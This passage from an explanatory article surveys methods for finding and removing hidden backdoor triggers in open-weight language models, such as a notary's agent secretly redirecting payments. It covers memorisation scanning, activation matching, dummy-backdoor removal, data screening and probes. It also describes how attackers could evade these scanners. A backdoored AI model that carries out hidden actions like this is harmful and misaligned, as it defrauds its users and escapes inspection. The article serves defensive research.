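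An attacker could train a model to evade this method. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter trigger and found that it damaged the hidden behaviour. In one version, the most relevant group dropped from 1st to 31st place, but the activation rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the model misfired on 8% of inputs that didn't meet the trigger. Their conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour seems a little too optimistic. A thief might be satisfied with stealing about half of large payments, and a busy investigator could miss a group in 31st place. The misfires would be a bigger problem for the thief than the lower activation rate.

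All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the most capable open-weight models are many times larger. The prompts were also ordinary user requests, whereas a personal agent receives a long mixture of profile data, emails and tool results.

### Searching for memorised examples

Microsoft's scanner instead tries to extract poisoned training examples from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text from there under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects the fragments that recur most often.

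Next, the scanner puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. When a fragment is a trigger, the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from what it would otherwise write. Scanning requires no training and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, so a website that hosts models could scan uploads routinely.

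The researchers tested the first step on 12 small models that carried the marker from Anthropic's sleeper-agent work. They compared 6,120 outputs from these models with the training data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the marker. The full scanner recovered working triggers from a broad range of models.

Inspection doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token marker did so about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to a partial trigger.

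A search for recurring fragments suits these markers because they are fixed strings. But the training examples for a notary trigger could describe the same circumstances in thousands of different ways. Words such as "notary" and "Ghent" might still recur, but so do many harmless words. The scanner also removes system prompts from the leaked text before it looks for fragments. If the attacker's examples put the city in the user's profile, as Huang and colleagues did, this step might delete that clue, though a specialist could change the step.

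Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea on a trigger based on meaning. They drew 512 short samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the trigger. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which nobody would find suspicious. The full scanner might have done better, since this test used only one sampling setting and stopped each sample after 30 tokens.

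Activation matching ranked that question second among the 512 samples, between a meaningless number and a piece of arithmetic. The two methods may therefore work well together, with one supplying prompts nobody would have thought of and the other picking out the few worth reading.

### Working back from a known action

Suppose the notary has caught the agent changing an account number and wants to know what triggered the change. One approach uses *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for patterns that make a model perform a known hidden action without its trigger. They then tried to work out the trigger by comparing each pattern with features inside the model that researchers can interpret.

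The study covered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", so it is directly relevant to context triggers. The method recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It also requires the investigator to know the hidden action, so it can't be used to screen a model that has never visibly misbehaved. A notary who saved the full input would do better with paired tests.

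### Removing a trigger without finding it

Further training can sometimes destroy a trigger that nobody has identified. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which defenders first train the model to respond to a trigger they choose, then train it to ignore that trigger. They do this in the hope that the unknown trigger will disappear too.

They tried the first step on 115 combinations of an unknown trigger and a defender's trigger. The defender's trigger failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the other 100, the unknown trigger met one of four fates:

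| Result after the first step | Cases |
|---|---|
| The unknown trigger no longer worked | 56 |
| The model still recognised it but no longer carried out the attacker's action | 19 |
| It worked less often | 10 |
| It still worked | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action, such as printing a fixed sentence.

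The second step removed most of the trigger behavior that remained after the first. The unknown trigger's activation rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action. A disproportionate number of these 40 runs involved triggers that the first step had already weakened or removed, so the combined success rate of 88% probably overstates the second step's effectiveness.

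Models with several triggers were harder to clean. The first step erased only 28 of 78 triggers (36%) when the attacker had planted two to four together. Removing the defender's own trigger afterwards still cleared 19 of 21.

The researchers also considered a defender who discovers one of the attacker's triggers and trains it away directly. Training away the known trigger disabled 52 of the 60 other triggers in the same models. Removing the trigger based on a range of IP addresses helped least. Afterwards, one model still sent money every time it received a request in French. A defender who removes one trigger therefore shouldn't assume that no others remain.

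Removal might not work as well on a real attack. In Huang's experiment, agents with the same kind of trigger announced it with the same phrase. When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities, the attacker's action never survived the first step. The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase, which a real attack would probably lack. How the attacker trained the model also mattered. When the researchers took five triggers that had survived the first step and taught the model the same behaviour from a different set of examples, four of the five disappeared.

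The cleaned models also kept some internal signs of recognising the old trigger, even when they behaved normally. It is unclear whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on chat models in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They planted triggers that made three models answer harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style of writing and a particular sentence structure. Before treatment, the models answered 55–93% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and afterwards they answered 0–7%. Simply training one of the models to refuse harmful requests worked much less well, leaving the rate for the Shakespearean trigger at 88%.

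But the defender in that study knew what behavior the attacker wanted. When the defender's trigger produced insults and the attacker's produced harmful answers, removing one did not reliably remove the other. Huang and colleagues always used different actions for the two triggers, yet their method usually worked. One possible reason is that their hidden actions were all tool calls by the same kind of agent, so they may have been more alike than insults and harmful answers are. For the notary, this suggests that removal is more likely to work against a redirected payment, which a defender can easily anticipate, than against subtly bad advice on a deed.

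Unlike testing, removal can reduce the risk from a trigger that testers have no realistic chance of activating. If the probability of such a trigger is 1%, clean test results barely change it, but a removal method that works 88% of the time lowers it to 0.12%. The 88% figure comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment, so the true benefit could be much smaller. The user also has no way to confirm that the removal worked.

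### Screening the training data

Poisoned training examples have to show the hidden behaviour in some form, so they may be easier to spot than the trigger in a finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger mixed conversations that favoured one politician into ordinary chat data. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a 1-to-5 scale of concern.

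| Share of data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The counts are tiny, but they are consistent with the screener catching about 40% of poisoned conversations, however rare they were. Across the three samples, it gave the top rating to 9 of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations expected, and each sample produced two false alarms. Flagged conversations became less likely to be poisoned only because there were fewer poisoned ones to find.

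If those rates held for a dataset of 100,000 conversations, 100 of them poisoned, the screener would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when only a few conversations are flagged, but someone with about 2,000 to read, nearly all of them harmless, would probably need a second filter.

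Lamerton and Roger's poisoned examples were also unusually easy to recognise, because they encouraged political violence. An example that teaches an agent to redirect a notary's payment might show only a transfer to an account number, so the screener would have to compare that number with the one in the seller's email. Lamerton and Roger expect that cleverer attacks could evade screening entirely.

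The bigger obstacle is that most open-weight releases don't include their training data. Developers can screen their own data before training, as can anyone who fine-tunes a model on examples collected from elsewhere, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that substitute datasets can't make up for the missing data when a backdoor is unknown, no matter how large and varied they are. It proposes WeightWatch, a method that uses none of the training data to look for behaviours added during fine-tuning.

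### Probes and samples of real use

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the trigger is met. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that simple probes could detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes are of little use without prompts that set off the backdoor, which an outside tester doesn't have. A targeted user might have such prompts without knowing it.

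Srivastava calculates how many samples a probe needs. Let α₁ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The quality of the probe is then γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the average harm in use to within *t*, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to collect

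*m* = 18 / (γ²*t*²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use, along with the same number of test inputs.

This formula doesn't include the test hit rate ε, because the probe works on the user's own inputs. But if the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, estimating the harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence still takes about 1.2 million inputs. The busier notary, with 4,000 inputs a year, would need 300 years to collect that many.

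This figure is only a rough guide. It is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer inputs may be enough, but the proof also contains an error, because its correction for the probe's mistakes fails when triggers are rare. For example, if triggered inputs always caused the maximum harm of 1 and made up 1.5% of the notary's inputs, the corrected estimate with the same probe would be about 0.24 harm per triggered input, however many samples the notary collected.

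Another part of the derivation is sound and more useful. If the probe flags a share *q* of inputs, the share that really meet the trigger is about

(*q* − (1 − α₀)) / γ

In a year, the probe would flag about 57 of the notary's 60 triggered inputs and 197 of the other 3,940. That makes *q* 6.35%, and the formula gives 1.5%, which is the true share of triggered inputs. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, so one year's inputs would be enough to show that some were triggered.

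However, the estimate is very sensitive to the probe's assumed accuracy. If the probe wrongly flags 6% of ordinary inputs instead of the assumed 5%, a model with no trigger would appear to have one that fires on 1.1% of inputs. The rate at which the probe misses triggering inputs is even harder to measure, because that requires examples known to meet the trigger.

A tester still needs real inputs, even with a substitute collection. Srivastava shows that using a substitute can add an error as large as the difference between the substitute and real inputs, multiplied by the gap in harm. If the substitute contains no large transfers by notaries in Ghent, that difference is at least 1.5%, and the possible error is as large as the whole risk the tester is trying to measure.

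### What an owner can do alone

Most of this work needs a specialist, but an owner can try the first step of Microsoft's approach at home. Software that runs open-weight models can usually generate text from an empty user turn. The owner can collect several hundred samples and look for oddly specific recurring subjects, such as notaries and bank transfers. This takes an evening and costs almost nothing. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean, since just one of 512 samples from the Harry Potter model exposed it.

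A specialist and the owner could divide the work of activation matching. Training the reference model takes expertise and suitable hardware, but a specialist has to do it only once for each suspect model, and the code is public. Anyone whose computer has enough memory to run both models could then score their own saved inputs without sharing them.

The owner would have an advantage over the specialist here, because the notary's real inputs contain the whole combination of facts. In Haselhorst's tests, prompts that met both parts of the federal trigger scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. The idea is untested on agents, and a reference model trained on short chats might differ from the suspect model on every long agent input. The notary would therefore have to compare inputs about large transfers with similar ones about small transfers and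 look for a jump in the score.

Removing a trigger is a job for a specialist. Huang and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory for each run, and a retrained agent must be tested again to check that it still does its ordinary work. A specialist could publish a cleaned copy, but people who downloaded it would be trusting another retrained model from someone they don't know.
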